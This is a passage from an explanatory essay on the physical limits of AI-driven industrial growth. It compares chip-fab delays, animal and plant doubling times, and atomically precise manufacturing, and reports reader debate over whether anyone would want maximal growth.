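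If automated industry could make its own advanced chips, delays would still limit how fast it grew. Making chips takes little computing. In Binder's figures for today's technology, the computing sector has a payback time of about ten days, which corresponds to a growth rate of 36 a year. The earlier formula for delays, g × exp(gT) = v, gives a rough estimate of growth if that computing has to be used well before the chips work. With a three-month delay for wafer processing, the shortest doubling time is 38 days, and adding a year to build the fab and its tools raises it to 3.7 months. Making the sector ten times as productive would reduce that only to 2.3 months, so shorter delays would help more than better chips.

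Growth also depends on the cost of computing. In a reply to a reader, djbinder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher than assumed could severely limit growth, but expected costs to fall enough to solve this before long. An emulation at the level of spiking neurons would cost more than 100,000 times as much as the human-level computing that Binder assumes.

### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

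Living things can reproduce much faster than factories. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks for robot doublings on flies and rats, which have brains and can do complicated things. They think bacteria may be too simple to be a good guide.

One reader objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible growth, so machines might grow faster than animals. The comparison with animals therefore doesn't set a limit on how fast machines could double. It shows that some complicated objects can double in days, but not that anything able to make steel or chips could do the same.

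Animals also have low closure. A rat makes more rats out of food, and other organisms have already done most of the chemical work of producing that food. A commenter who had studied self-replicating space probes estimated that an animal needs about 1 megajoule per kilogram to obtain its material, while a machine needs about 100 because industry has to extract metals from rock. If industrial equipment uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, it takes between four months and three years to use as much energy as making its own mass requires. These rough figures suggest that animals reproduce quickly in large part because of their food.

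A reply pointed out that plants make their own food and can still grow quickly, citing a study in which duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days. But duckweed takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it does not have to purify rock. Binder notes that the fastest algae double in a couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, move energy over long distances or hold a large, stable shape.

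Another reader suggested combining the two approaches. Engineered organisms would multiply as fast as flies, then merge and transform into large animals that could build ordinary mines and factories. This might solve the shortage of robot bodies, but the organisms would still have to build fabs before they could make chips like today's. This approach would help digital minds most if someone also found a way to grow computers.

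### Atomically precise manufacturing

The most extreme proposal is atomically precise manufacturing, in which molecule-sized machines would place atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes this as the last of three phases of industrial growth, after a first phase in which AI directs human workers and a second in which machines reproduce on their own.

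Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller objects are quicker to build because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. If molecular machines could make a wide range of products, including chips, they would also solve the closure problem, because one kind of machine could replace thousands of specialised tools.

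The commenter who compared food with ore doubted that small size helps this much. Molecular machines shed heat easily when spread out, but once they pile up, the heat has to escape through the pile's outer surface, as it does from a large machine. They would also still have to extract metals from rock. Binder comes to a similar conclusion about energy. A molecular power system that stored energy overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to reproduce, because it would need much the same batteries and cables. If it did everything on the spot, the thickness of the solar panels would limit how fast it could double, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

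Some readers thought this made the slower phases irrelevant. One suspected that a superintelligent AI would need only a single laboratory and a few days to develop molecular machines. No experiment supports that estimate. The molecular machines in cells can copy themselves, but only in water and from a narrow range of materials. Nobody has made a system of this kind that can build processors or power cables. An AI could design such machines quickly, but it would still have to test them. Atomically precise manufacturing might therefore allow doubling in days, but there is little reason to expect this by any particular date.

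### Who would want so much growth

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also debated whether anyone would choose to grow at the maximum rate. One argued that, as long as humans stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more goods, and asked "who is buying a car every other day?" Another replied by comparing this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the builder doesn't need the local animals to buy anything.

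The sceptic answered that this gives up the assumption of human control. The reply was that people who controlled AI could still want enormous amounts of industry, for an arms race or to remake the world to fit an ideology. The sceptic accepted this possibility but saw it as a special case rather than the normal result of economic growth.

The bounds only concern what industry could do if its owners reinvested everything, so the objection does not affect them, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. A government might double its factories every few months during an arms race and stop once it felt secure. Digital minds could add to demand, since each new one needs hardware and electricity, but only if someone wanted to run them or they had income of their own.
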